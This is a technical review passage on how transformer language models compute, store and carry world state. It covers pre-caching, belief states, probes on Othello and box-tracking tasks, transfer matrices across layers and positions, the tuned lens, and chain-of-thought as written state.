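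Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues (2026), in *The Recurrent Transformer*, add recurrence across steps with a small change to attention. In a standard transformer, the keys and values that a layer offers to later tokens come from the layer's input. In their design they come from its output, so a later token can read a result that the same layer has already computed. If z_{t-1} is the output at the previous token and attention focuses entirely on that token, the layer's update in simplified form is

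z_t = z_{t-1} + x_t + MLP(x_t + z_{t-1})

which leaves out normalisation and assumes that attention copies z_{t-1} unchanged. This is a recurrent network inside a single layer. The layer can also still attend directly to any earlier token, so it doesn't have to squeeze the whole past into one vector. The modified transformer by Fan and colleagues goes further and lets the lowest layer read results from the top.

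The drawback is that a layer can no longer process tokens in parallel during training. Oncescu and colleagues reduce the slowdown by reorganising how the hardware moves data, without changing the result. Mozer and colleagues suggest adding recurrence only late in training, or passing state forward once per sentence or block of text instead of once per token. They think some sequential training is unavoidable for arbitrary updates. DeltaNet avoids it because linear updates, unlike arbitrary ones, are easy to merge.

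With 300 million parameters, a six-layer recurrent transformer reached a loss of 2.86 on web text (lower is better), compared with 2.917 for a standard six-layer transformer and 2.892 for a standard 24-layer one. Recurrence seems to make up for some of the missing depth, but predicting web text is not a direct test of state tracking. The design also does not force a layer to carry a world state, since attention can still go back to the original tokens. Oncescu and colleagues show that the network could implement a recurrent update, but explicitly do not claim that training would produce one.

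## How training decides what is computed in advance

A network's architecture limits which states it can compute, and training determines which of those it computes. A transformer with enough layers to update the states of all three boxes after every operation might still compute them only when the question arrives. Training adjusts the weights to reduce prediction errors, so it favours computing a state at a token position only if that improves the prediction there or at a later position.

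### Two parts of the gradient

In the box example, consider the vector at the end of "Move everything in Box B to Box C". The network uses it to predict the next word, "Put". Every later position can also read it through attention, including the one that has to name the objects in Box A. The gradient measures how a small change to this vector would change the total prediction error, and it has two parts:

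∂ℓ/∂h_{t,l} = ∂ℓ_t/∂h_{t,l} + Σ_{j>t} ∂ℓ_j/∂h_{t,l}

Here ℓ_j is the error at position j and ℓ is the total. The first part favours information that helps to predict the next token. The fact that the coin is now in Box C hardly helps to predict "Put", so only the second part can favour storing it. The second part is zero for the last layer, which later positions can't read.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, split the gradient of the weights in the same way. They call it "pre-caching" when a model computes something that doesn't help at the current position but helps later. The alternative, which they call "breadcrumbs", is that features useful at the current position also happen to be useful later. The board in Othello-GPT could be a breadcrumb, since the network needs it for the current move anyway.

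Pre-caching can be measured by comparing ordinary training with myopic training, which leaves out the second part of the gradient. In myopic training, the network still learns to use earlier vectors at later positions, but errors at later positions no longer change how those vectors are computed. If ordinary training reaches a much lower loss than myopic training, pre-caching accounts for the difference.

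### How much networks prepare

Wu and colleagues first built a task that a small network can hardly solve without pre-caching. At each position, the network reads a random number x_n and a switch. If the switch is off, it outputs x_n. If the switch is on, it outputs sin(10x_{n-1}) + ... + sin(10x_{n-10}). A two-layer network can compute one sine per position in the first layer and add up ten of them in the second. Without pre-caching, it has to compute all ten sines at once when the switch is on.

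With the switch on 1% of the time, later positions need only about one sine in ten. The ordinary network still computed sin(10x_n) at position n, although the output there never depends on it. A linear probe could read the sine after the first layer, and the probe can't have worked it out from x_n, because x_n and sin(10x_n) have almost no linear relationship. The ordinary network's loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for always answering zero. So a transformer can learn to compute something in advance even if it will probably never be used, if computing it later is too hard.

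Ordinary text seems to favour pre-caching much less. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter networks with GPT-2's design on passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not read earlier hidden states had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic network kept about 94% of the benefit of context. It did slightly better than the ordinary network at the start of a passage and fell behind later.

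The gap grew with size in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These models started from checkpoints that had already been trained in the ordinary way, so the gap partly reflects how well each size adapts to a new training method. The short passages also leave little room for state that only becomes useful hundreds of tokens later. There is some indirect evidence of preparation at larger scales. *From Tokens to States* (2026) cites a finding by Dong and colleagues that hidden states at the prompt encode general attributes of the whole upcoming response, although these could also be breadcrumbs.

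The effect is larger for multiplication. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit number, the ordinary network was 99% accurate and the myopic one 26%. Wu and colleagues also added zeros to the numbers, which gives a network more positions to compute in without adding anything difficult to predict. For pairs of five-digit numbers, the extra zeros reduced the myopic network's accuracy from 39% to 5% but improved the ordinary network's.

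### Belief states

A network that prepares for every possible continuation needs to know more than its next prediction requires. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested for this with hidden Markov models, which emit tokens as they move at random between hidden states. An observer who sees only the tokens can't usually be certain of the hidden state. The best they can do is to keep a probability for each one, and this set of probabilities is the belief state η. After a token x, it becomes

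η' = η T^(x) / (η T^(x) **1**)

where T^(x) holds the probability of each move that emits x, **1** is a column of ones, and the division makes the new probabilities sum to one. This has the same form as s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t). In a game such as Othello the players can see everything, so the belief state amounts to the board.

One of their examples repeats a pattern: a 0, a 1, then a random bit. Suppose an observer starts at an unknown point in the pattern. If they see "01", the next bit is the random one, and the bit after it must be 0. If they see "10", the next bit is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the bit after it has only a one in four chance of being 0. The observer should therefore make the same prediction for the next token in both cases, but different predictions for the token after it.

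Shai and colleagues trained four-layer transformers with 64-dimensional residual streams on two other processes. In the first, Mess3, different belief states generally give different next-token predictions. The belief states form a fractal inside a triangle, and a linear map from the last layer's activations recovered it closely. The match improved during training, held up on inputs not used to fit the map, and disappeared when the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs.

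The second process, RRXOR, emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but the network needs it to predict the third. No single layer represented the 36 belief states well. When Shai and colleagues joined the activations of all the layers at a position into one long vector, a linear map recovered the belief states from it. Distances between the recovered states matched those between the true belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched those between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

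The last layer can discard any distinction that doesn't affect the next token. Its output at each position receives gradient only from the loss on that position's next-token prediction, so nothing in training favours keeping information there that only later predictions need. A researcher who probes only the last layer could therefore miss a state that the network has computed and that later positions use.

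This does not explain why the earlier layers also fail on their own. Each may hold a different part of the belief state, with some layers removing what earlier ones added. But the long vector also gives the regression several times as many numbers to fit with, and the controls Shai and colleagues describe are for Mess3. Even if the belief state is spread across layers, no layer at a later position could read it all at once, because each layer attends only to the output of the layer below. A belief state spread out this way is therefore a poor candidate for a state that the network carries forward.

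Shai and colleagues argue that a network has to preserve these distinctions because they will matter later. A recurrent network does have to preserve them, but a transformer can look up the first bit later. They acknowledge that the argument is less clear for transformers, and cite a hand-built transformer that solves RRXOR without representing belief states linearly. They did not test whether the network uses the belief states. Myopic training on RRXOR would show whether the extra distinctions depend on the gradient from later positions.

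### Building a belief from separate tokens

The formula for η' updates the previous belief, but a network can reach nearly the same result in another way. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 does it. Attention starts from the average probability of each hidden state and adds a separate correction for every token seen so far:

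P(S_d) + Σ_s [P(S_d | z_s) − P(S_d)]

S_d is the hidden state at position d, and z_s is the token at position s. Each correction depends on one token and how long ago it appeared. Older tokens carry less information about the current state, so the attention weights shrink with distance. In one of the processes studied, each further step back multiplies the weight by 0.55.

Evidence from several tokens does not combine by simple addition, so the sum is not the correct belief. After attention, the activations form a fractal that differs from the true one, and the MLP then reshapes it to roughly match. The theory matched the attention weights and the intermediate fractal closely for moderately informative tokens, and less well outside that range.

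Some settings of Mess3 require corrections that alternate in sign with distance. Attention weights can't be negative, so a network with one head learned only an incomplete version of these corrections, while a network with two heads used one head for each sign.

With only one layer, the network has to rebuild the state. This example shows in detail how a transformer can replace a step-by-step update with a sum over the past, but deeper networks might solve the same task differently.

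### Keeping what the goal requires

In planning tasks, a network may need only a few facts about the current situation to choose its next action. Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, gave language models a row of containers with objects in them and a description of how the objects should end up. The models had to write the moves, grabs and puts that would produce that arrangement. Llama2-13B succeeded 3% of the time when given two worked examples and 88% of the time after fine-tuning.

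They trained two-layer probes on the vector from which the model predicts its next action. In the scores below, 0 is no better than guessing according to how common each answer is, and 100 is perfect.

| Fact about the situation | Two worked examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| where the agent is | 16.8 | 97.5 |
| what is in the container there | 44.0 | 90.9 |
| where the next object to handle is | 17.5 | 91.7 |
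| which object to handle next | 11.6 | 79.6 |
| what is in every container | 3.5 | 7.8 |
| what the containers are called | 21.1 | 18.0 |

Fine-tuning greatly improved recovery of the facts that determine the next action and barely changed recovery of the others. Those other facts were still available in the model, since probes on the vectors at the objects' own mentions recovered the objects' locations with a score of 95.7. Much of that score may come from the opening description, because each plan takes only two to six actions and many objects stay where they started.

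Changing the task gives better evidence that training causes the pattern. In the original task, the objects' colours make no difference. When Li, Cao and Cheung added a painting action and target colours, the score for the colour information relevant to objects within reach rose from 0 to 37.7, while the score for the colours of all objects stayed near zero. Adding random legal moves to the training examples did not make the model represent more of the whole situation.

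Li, Cao and Cheung also point out that the legal moves in Othello determine most of the board, so a successful probe of the board may have found only the information needed to predict the next move.

### Objectives that reward a complete state

Some training methods directly reward a vector that contains everything relevant to the future. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) combines an encoder that reads the beginning of a sequence from left to right with one that reads the end from right to left. The network has to use the two resulting vectors to predict both the token after the beginning and the token before the end. Training uses every possible pair of beginning and end in a sequence.

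If these predictions are perfect, the vector for the beginning is provably a belief state. Given that vector and an empty ending, the network can generate the last token of the sequence, then use the vector and that token to generate the second-last, and so on back to the present. All its information about the past has to come from that vector.

Hu and colleagues prove that a network can predict the next token perfectly even if the vector it predicts from is not a belief state. Training the network to predict several future tokens separately doesn't guarantee a belief state either. For example, two distributions over the next two bits can both give each bit a 50% chance of being 0, although the bits always match in one distribution and always differ in the other. A network can therefore predict each bit correctly without distinguishing the two distributions. These proofs concern only the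 vector just before the output, so they don't rule out a belief state in earlier layers.

Hu and colleagues tested the Belief State Transformer on star graphs, where several paths lead out from a central node and the network has to write the path to a given goal. Only the first step requires planning. After that, each node leads to just one other, so an ordinary network quickly learns to follow the edges. But it chooses the first step at random, so on a graph with d paths it is right at most 1/d of the time. The Belief State Transformer learned all three kinds of graph tested, which had two or five paths and path lengths from 5 to 20. A network that predicted the whole path at once solved only the smallest. Removing either the backward encoder or the prediction of the previous token reduced the Belief State Transformer to guessing.

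Changing the objective has a large effect here, but the graph stays fixed, so the task doesn't test state updates. Hu and colleagues also did not probe for a world state.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) proposes training a transformer to predict its own next hidden state. If each hidden state is enough to predict the next token, and each hidden state together with that token is enough to predict the next hidden state, then any hidden state determines the probability of every continuation. This training objective comes close to rewarding the update s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t). However, attention could still recompute the belief state at each position from the whole text instead of updating the previous one.

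### Where the main experiments placed their losses

The experiments on games, permutations and boxes differ in how often a prediction depends on the state.

| Experiment | Where the training loss falls | What the prediction needs | Where probes found the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | every move | most of the board | at every move |
| Chess | every character | the pieces at some characters, mainly the format at others | at the full stop, but hardly at some other characters |
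| Permutations | every reordering | the complete arrangement | at every position |
| Boxes | every token of general text and code | usually one object or one box | mainly the queried box, at the final "the" |

The pattern fits the first part of the gradient well, since networks represented the whole state at the positions where the next prediction depended on most of it. Chess is the most useful comparison because the loss applies to every character, yet the same network represents the board much better at some characters than at others.

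Loss placement explains the box experiments less well. The question comes at the end of the prompt, but Tang and colleagues used pretrained language models, so its position had no effect on training. Loss placement could explain their result only if predicting ordinary text and code also mostly requires information about one thing at a time. That seems plausible, but nobody has measured it.

Predicting the operations in the box prompts also requires some of the state. After "Remove the shoe from Box", the next token is the number of the box that holds the shoe. To predict it, a model needs only the shoe's location, which it can look up. Training on such text would favour the index of objects and boxes, which Tang and colleagues found, over a complete list of contents.

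A network sometimes computes in advance even when the question comes late, as the sine task shows. It is more likely to put off the computation if the remaining layers are enough to work out the answer, as they are when the description of each operation names the objects involved. Differences in the update rule may therefore explain part of the disagreement, and so may the difference between small networks trained on a single task and large ones trained on varied data. Loss placement probably explains much of the contrast between Othello and the boxes, but the existing experiments change too many things at once to show how much.

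Liu and colleagues came closest to isolating how training decides what is computed in advance. They hid some of the states in their permutation data and found that transformers had trouble learning the task, but they measured only accuracy and not where the networks kept the state.

A cleaner test would train two identical networks on the same Othello games. One would predict a move at every position. The other would predict only the legal moves at the end, after a special token. The token is needed because a network that might have to predict after any move, without warning, would still have to compute the board every time. If the board could not be read from the second network's activations mid-game, the difference between the networks would be due to where the loss was applied. If the board could be read, adding myopic training, which blocks the gradient from the final prediction to earlier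 positions, would show whether that gradient had caused the network to compute it.

In the eight-move permutation example, a scan that only has to give the final arrangement needs the product of moves 5 and 6 at position 6, but never the arrangement after six moves. A network trained with a loss only at the end could therefore store the product there without the arrangement. To test this with boxes, researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on prompts that ask about a random box after every operation and another on prompts that ask only at the end, then probe both after each sentence. The prompts should include operations that don't name the objects, such as "Move everything in Box B to Box C".

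## Testing for a stable format by moving probes across positions and layers

A simple way to check whether a network stores an Othello board in the same format after moves 10 and 40 is to train a probe on activations after move 10 and apply it after move 40 without retraining. Decoding the board with a separate probe at each position doesn't show that the format is the same, because the two probes may use different directions in the activations.

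### The transfer matrix

In general, a researcher trains a probe on the vectors h_{t,l} from position t and layer l, then applies it unchanged to the vectors h_{t',l'} from another position or layer. For a linear probe and a yes-or-no question, the answer is the sign of

w_{t,l} · h_{t',l'} + b_{t,l}

where w_{t,l} holds the probe's weights and b_{t,l} is a constant that sets its threshold. A transfer matrix lists the accuracy of these answers, with a row for each place of training and a column for each place of testing. The diagonal, where the two places are the same, holds the ordinary probe results. Othello-GPT has eight layers and 59 input positions, so its full matrix would have 472 rows. It is easier to fix the layer and vary the position, or the reverse.

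The table below shows one row from each of four idealised matrices, as percentages. The probe comes from position 1, and guessing would score 50%.

| Format of the state | Tested at 1 | Tested at 2 | Tested at 3 | Tested at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stable | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| changing | 100 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| replaced, then restored | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| reversed at every step | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

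A new probe trained at each position would score 100% there in all four cases. If the format is stable, every row of the matrix looks like the first one here, and the high scores fill a square block. If the format keeps changing, each probe works only near the position where it was trained, so the high scores form a diagonal band. Away from the diagonal, a score near 50% means the probe no longer distinguishes the two answers, while 0% means it distinguishes them perfectly but swaps them.

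The method comes from neuroscience. King and Dehaene (2014), in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*, call it temporal generalization and apply it to recordings of brain activity, using moments in time instead of token positions. In their simulations, a sustained signal, a chain of short signals and a signal that returns later all looked the same on the diagonal of the matrix and differed only in the off-diagonal entries.

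Brain recordings show both main patterns. *Two Distinct Dynamic Modes* (King, Gramfort and colleagues, 2014) measured the brain's magnetic activity while people listened to groups of five sounds. When the last sound differed from the four before it, a series of short-lived activity patterns followed, which gives a diagonal band. When the whole group was unexpected, one activity pattern lasted several hundred milliseconds, which gives a square.

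King and Dehaene also describe a reversal, in an experiment by Carlson and colleagues. Classifiers trained to read an image's position from brain activity when the image appeared scored below chance when it disappeared. King and Dehaene leave the cause open, but the cause of a reversal in Othello-GPT is known.

### Two labels for the same disc

Because Othello-GPT stores discs as "mine" or "yours", its label for a black disc switches at every position, even when no move touches the disc. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let p_t be +1 when Black moves next and −1 when White does. The network stores roughly c × p_t along the direction that separates "mine" from "yours" for the disc's square.

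A probe for "black" trained only where Black moves next learns that a positive value means black. Where White moves next, a positive value means white, so the probe gets every disc wrong. The table below gives the ideal percentages for filled squares.

| Trained where | Black/white, tested with Black to move | Black/white, tested with White to move | Mine/yours, tested with Black to move | Mine/yours, tested with White to move |
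|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black moves next | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| White moves next | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Both halves of the table describe the same activations, but the format appears to reverse at every move with black/white labels and appears stable with mine/yours labels. A transfer matrix can therefore only show whether the format is stable for a given choice of labels.

The real network comes close to this ideal. Nanda trained one probe on Black's turns and one on White's, and found their directions were nearly opposite. Each probe worked well on the other player's turns once he swapped "mine" and "yours", though less well in the corners. He left out the first five and last five moves, where the network seemed to behave differently.

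Including empty squares would make the reversal harder to spot. About half the squares are empty in an average position, and an inverted probe still classifies those correctly, so its accuracy would be about 50% instead of 0%. In a single black/white probe trained on all positions, the two opposite directions cancel out. If the probe classifies the empty half correctly and does no better than chance on the colours of the rest, it should score about 75%. Nanda and colleagues report between 74.4% and 75.0% at every layer after the embedding, so this account explains the linear probes' failure almost exactly.

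The format is also weak evidence that the network rebuilds the board at each position instead of copying it from the previous one. A head that copied an untouched disc would have to reverse its sign, although a single linear map can do that. Rebuilding the board produces the right sign more directly, because the heads that attend to every second move already separate the current player's moves from the opponent's.

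### One probe for many positions

Nanda and colleagues trained one mine/yours probe per layer to cover every position in a game. In the later layers these probes are almost perfectly accurate, so each square must have directions that work at nearly every position. This is good evidence for a stable format, even without a transfer matrix.

A probe trained at a single position might still fail elsewhere. Early in a game, the player who placed a disc usually still owns it, so a probe trained at move 10 could learn to read who placed each disc and then fail at move 40, even though a direction that works at both positions exists. The threshold can also cause errors, because most squares are empty at move 10 and the probe learns to favour "empty", which is a poor default late in the game. Tang and colleagues dealt with unequal frequencies in one of their box experiments by giving rare answers more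 weight in training, which would also help here.

In chess, Karvonen trained separate probes for White's and Black's turns. Their high accuracy implies that the format is shared within each player's turns, but doesn't show whether it is shared between the two players' turns. The language models that Bogdan and Lindsey studied clearly change format between positions, since they use almost unrelated directions for the current character's trait and the previous character's trait.

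*Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) tested probes across every pair of positions in a recurrent network, an LSTM language model. It studied how the network stores whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural until it reaches the verb. This state is much simpler than that of a board, but the network has to keep it while processing other words. In the test sentences, five words separated the subject from the verb, and one of them was a noun of the opposite number, such as "estimates" after a singular subject.

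Giulianelli and colleagues first trained one probe on all the words together to detect whether the subject was singular or plural. It worked best at the subject and the verb and less well in between, even though the network usually chose the right form of the verb. They therefore trained a separate probe at each word and tested it at all the others. In sentences that the network handled correctly, probes from the five words in between transferred well to each other, while those from the subject and the verb transferred poorly. The network seems to store the subject's number in one format when it reads the subject and then convert it to another for the words in between.

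An LSTM can access earlier words only through its state, so it must have carried the number across this change of format. Giulianelli and colleagues also used their probes to correct the state just after the subject, which greatly improved the network's choice of verb. A probe's failure to transfer is therefore not evidence that a network has dropped the state and recomputed it.

In sentences where the network chose the wrong verb, the probes scored below chance after the misleading noun. This suggests that the network held the number of the misleading noun, which would also explain the wrong verb. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude instead that the network no longer held any information about number at that point, but in that case the probes would have scored at chance.

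### Formats that shift between layers

Each layer of a transformer has its own weights and can add anything to the residual stream, so the format may change from layer to layer. Nanda trained a board probe after layer 6 (the seventh layer, counting from zero) and tested it at other layers. It worked well after layer 4 but less well after layers 3 and 7. Probes trained on layer 7 still read the board almost perfectly, so the moved probe probably did worse there because the format had changed.

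The box example shows two ways this can happen. Suppose a network marks the coin's location after layer 5 with +1 for Box A and −1 for Box C along one axis. If layer 6 rotates this information onto another axis, the old probe can no longer distinguish the boxes. If layer 6 instead adds 3 to every vector along the original axis, the values become 4 and 2, and the old probe outputs "Box A" every time. If both boxes are equally common, the old probe's accuracy is 50% in either case, although a new probe trained after layer 6 would be perfect.

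In the second case, the old direction still ranks every Box A text above every Box C text, and only the threshold is wrong. King and Dehaene recommend the area under the curve (AUC), a score that measures this ranking and doesn't depend on the threshold. The AUC would be 100% after the shift and 50% after the rotation.

The same problem arises when researchers try to read a language model's next-token prediction from its middle layers. The simplest method, the logit lens, applies the final output step directly to an earlier layer's vector. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that this often fails. In more than half the layers of two models, the logit lens's top prediction was often the last token the model had read.

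Their tuned lens adds a correction for each layer l:

TunedLens_l(h) = LogitLens(A_l h + b_l)

The matrix A_l can undo a rotation, and the vector b_l can undo a shift. Belrose and colleagues train both to match the model's own final prediction instead of the correct next token, which makes the lens less likely to learn information that the model lacks. The corrected predictions were much better in every model family tested, so the earlier layers contained much of the information that the logit lens had failed to decode.

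Belrose and colleagues also tested each layer's correction on other layers of Pythia-12B. Corrections usually transferred to nearby layers with little loss, but they transferred worse between layers whose activations had different statistics. From layer 5 onwards, a few components of the activations vary far more than the rest, and corrections trained on these layers did worse on earlier layers than corrections trained on earlier layers did on these. A low score in one direction can therefore reflect such differences in scale, so the other direction is worth checking too.

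These results concern next-token predictions, but the same idea would work for world state. A researcher could fit a linear map from layer 9 to layer 5 using the activations alone, then apply the old layer-5 probe to the result. If the researcher trained the map with the correct board positions as labels, it would amount to a new probe, and its success would not be evidence about the old format.

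### Published matrices for world state

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) comes closest to a full transfer matrix for world state. It trained 243 probes on a puzzle-solving transformer, one for each pair of a "substructure" and a digit. That number matches Sudoku, which has nine digits and a total of 27 rows, columns and boxes. Probes trained on layers 1 to 3 failed at every later layer, while those trained on layers 4 to 7 were almost perfect across layers 4 to 7.

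The paper concludes that the world model is absent in the early layers, appears at layer 4 and stays stable. The sharp block of successful transfer is good evidence of a stable format from layer 4 to layer 7. But the failure of probes trained on layers 1 to 3 to transfer to other layers is not enough to show that the state is absent in those early layers. The probes would also have to fail on their own layers to suggest that the state is absent there, or at least not linearly readable.

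A second experiment trained probes at the marker that ends the puzzle's clues and tested them at later positions, as the network wrote its solution. In the middle layers, the probes' AUC stayed at 1.0 to the end. The paper describes this as a world model that the network maintains throughout generation. The format does seem constant, but a network that recomputed the state at every step would give the same result.

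Literature searches found no full transfer matrix for the board in Othello or chess, or for the contents of boxes, though one may exist. One would be easy to produce for Othello, because the network and the code for training probes are public.

### Shared structure across squares

A probe could also share part of its format between squares. The usual linear probe for Othello has 192 separate directions, three for each of the 64 squares, and nothing in it relates "mine at C4" to "mine at D4". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe that has to reuse its parts. It learns one vector r_s for each square and one vector f_c for each of "mine", "yours" and "empty". A linear map M turns the activation h into a matrix B, and the score for colour c on square s is

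score(s, c) = r_s^T B f_c, with B = M(h)

This probe uses 52 numbers per square and two per colour. It reached 99% accuracy in the seventh layer with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary probe. Compressing the ordinary probe to about the same size with a standard method gave only 85% accuracy, so the directions share structure that generic compression doesn't capture.

The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board. About 60% of the vectors nearest to each square's vector belonged to neighbouring squares on the board. The number of rows and columns between two squares explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. When Lee and colleagues replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same boards, that 54% fell to 24%. The set of boards that occur in play therefore explains only part of the layout in the vectors.

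Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network itself computes with these parts. They also fitted a new probe at every layer, so their results show structure shared between squares, not between layers or positions. A natural next test is to keep the square and colour vectors from one layer and refit only M at another. But M holds about 94% of the probe's parameters, so this would be close to training a new probe. The test would be informative only if vectors from an unrelated network did clearly worse.

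### From a stable format to a persistent state

Successful transfer means different things across layers and across positions. If the same probe works from layer 4 to layer 7 at one position, the simplest explanation is that the information stayed in the residual stream.

Transfer across positions is weaker evidence. Every position uses the same weights, so a network that rebuilds the board after each move will normally write it in the same format each time. A square block across positions is therefore expected whether the network rebuilds the board or carries it forward.

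A version of the patching test from the box example could distinguish the two. In Othello-GPT, one could reverse the disc at C4 after move 20 by editing the activations along the mine/yours direction for that square, leaving the input moves and the rest of the vector unchanged. The same mine/yours probe could then read C4 after moves 21, 22 and so on. Replacing the whole vector would also change its record of move 20, which a network needs to rebuild the board.

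If the network carries the board through that position, C4 should keep its new colour until a move flips it. If it rebuilds the board from the moves, the original colour should return at move 21. The edit has to come early enough in the stack for later positions to use it. Repeating it at each layer and position would give a second matrix, which shows how far each edit reaches. Combined with the transfer matrix, it could distinguish these cases:

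| | The edit changes the state at later positions | The edit does not |
|---|---|---|
| The probe transfers | carried in one format | rebuilt in one format, or carried by another route |
| The probe fails, but a new one works | carried and converted | rebuilt in another format, or carried by another route |

The subject's grammatical number in the LSTM is an example of state that a network carries and converts. Othello-GPT belongs in the top row, but the edits by Li, Hopkins and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues changed only the latest position, so we can't tell from them which column it belongs in.

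If the edit has no effect, the network might still be computing the board after move 21 from a copy at an earlier position, such as move 18, as it would in an associative scan. The researcher could rule this out by reversing C4's colour at every position up to move 20. If the original colour still appeared at move 21, the network must have recovered it from the moves or from some record of the board that the probe does not detect. Random edits of the same size would show whether the changes had just damaged the network.

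## State written into generated text

A language model can also keep state in the text it generates. Suppose a transformer computes in one of its top layers that the coin is now in Box C. Later positions can read this result only in the layers above that one. But if the model writes "C: coin", the result becomes part of the input, and every layer, including the first, can use it at every later position.

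Each time the model writes out the state, it can therefore use all of its layers again for the next update. People usually describe a chain of thought, the text a model writes between a question and its answer, as reasoning, but it also stores state.

### A state line after each operation

In the box example, suppose the model writes a line listing the contents of all three boxes after every operation. In the table, each word, letter and punctuation mark counts as one token, and the network is an idealised one that reads the old state in one layer and applies each update in another.

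| Operation | State line | Tokens written so far | Layer with the new state, nothing written | Layer with the new state, with state lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move everything in Box B to Box C | A: key; B: empty; C: coin. | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Put the stamp in Box B | A: key; B: stamp; C: coin. | 24 | 3 | 2 |
| Move everything in Box C to Box A | A: key, coin; B: stamp; C: empty. | 38 | 4 | 2 |

With state lines, two layers are still enough after 100 operations, while a model without them needs 101. However, the model with state lines has to generate at least 1,200 tokens. Each token takes a full pass through the network, so a 32-layer model would run more than 38,000 layers one after another.

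The model also has to express the state in tokens. A single token can name any of the 120 arrangements of five objects if the vocabulary has a word for each, while an Othello board would take about 64 tokens. Choosing a token rounds the result to one definite value, so small errors don't build up as they can when the model passes on a vector, but a wrong token stays in the text.

Old state lines also stay in the text, so the model has to use the latest one. To save tokens, it could write only what changed, such as "B: empty; C: coin", but it would then have to find the latest entry for each box whose contents it needed.

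### How much written steps add

In theory, writing out intermediate steps greatly expands the range of problems a transformer can solve. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) considers transformers with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per value. Without written steps, they can solve only problems in AC0, a class smaller than TC0 that excludes problems as simple as parity. With T written steps, and vectors whose size grows with the logarithm of the input length, they can solve any problem solvable by a Boolean circuit of size T. Roughly, each written token can record the output of one gate for later steps to use. In the paper's experiments, written steps greatly improved accuracy on tasks such as combining permutations, especially in networks with few layers.

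According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), letting the number of written steps grow with the logarithm of the input length adds little, while letting it grow in proportion to the length adds power on sequential problems. For 100 reorderings, logarithmic growth gives about seven written tokens and proportional growth gives about a hundred. With one token per reordering, the network only has to combine the last written arrangement with the next reordering, so even permutations of five objects need no extra depth. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) reports that if the number of steps can grow as any polynomial of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

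The proofs typically make a transformer imitate a simple machine step by step. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that the generated tokens record the machine's state and the contents of its tape. The transformer finds the machine's position on the tape, however, by adding up all the movements written so far. Even in these constructions, the network carries part of the state forward in the text and recomputes another part from what it has written.

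### What a network computes between written states

These proofs don't show that training finds such a solution. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with GPT-2's design on the three 60-element groups that Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal had used. The network reads the whole list of inputs, then writes one token for the state after each input.

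The networks were almost perfect even on sequences 100 times as long as their number of layers. Looped and recurrent transformers lost accuracy on longer sequences, and so did transformers with "pause" tokens, which provide extra passes through the network but record no state. Extra computation alone was therefore not enough. A network that writes its states is also easier to train, because the training text supplies the correct previous state and the network has to learn only one update at a time.

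Zhang and colleagues used patching to find the components that matter for one update. The first MLP processes the next input at that input's own position. Attention heads then move the input to the position of the last written state, where the MLPs in the final layers combine the two and promote the token for the new state.

The last of the twelve MLPs accounts for 72% of the increase in the correct state's score. Later positions can't read that MLP's output, so most of the increase can affect the next step only through the generated token.

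Many neurons in these final MLPs respond to particular states. There are 3,600 combinations of an old state and an input, and 60 of them lead to any given new state. Zhang and colleagues compared the combinations that activated each neuron most with the 60 that lead to each state. They assigned 90.0% of the neurons in the last MLP to a state, 79.6% in the second-last and 38.7% in the third-last. The threshold for assigning a neuron was low, an F1 score of 0.2, although a random neuron would score only about 0.017. About 15.5% of the neurons in the last MLP matched a state perfectly.

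Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network contains a finite state automaton, which is a set of states with a rule for moving between them. They have good evidence for the rule, but the network's weights hold only that rule, and the current state is mostly in the text.

They also trained networks on text that left out some of the intermediate states. At the last written state, linear probes could read the next three states, with later states becoming readable in later layers. Suppressing the first of these three also made the second almost unreadable, so the network seems to apply the updates one after another in successive layers. A network can therefore write fewer states if it has enough layers to compute the missing ones.

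Writing out states did not make the networks generalize to longer sequences. Networks trained on up to 20 inputs were 99% accurate at length 20, 52.7% at length 23 and 0% at length 30, while an LSTM remained 100% accurate. The update is the same at every step, but the network also has to find the right input in the list, and that search may be what fails. Writing each state directly after its operation, as in the box table, would make the search unnecessary.

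### Thinking of a number

If a user asks a model to think of a number, the model may reply that it has done so but not write the number. Randomness in generation affects only which tokens are chosen, so whenever the text is the same, the activations before the next question are also the same, apart from rounding. The model therefore can't have picked 3 in one run and 8 in another. At most, it could recompute a default number, such as 7, from the conversation whenever a question requires it.

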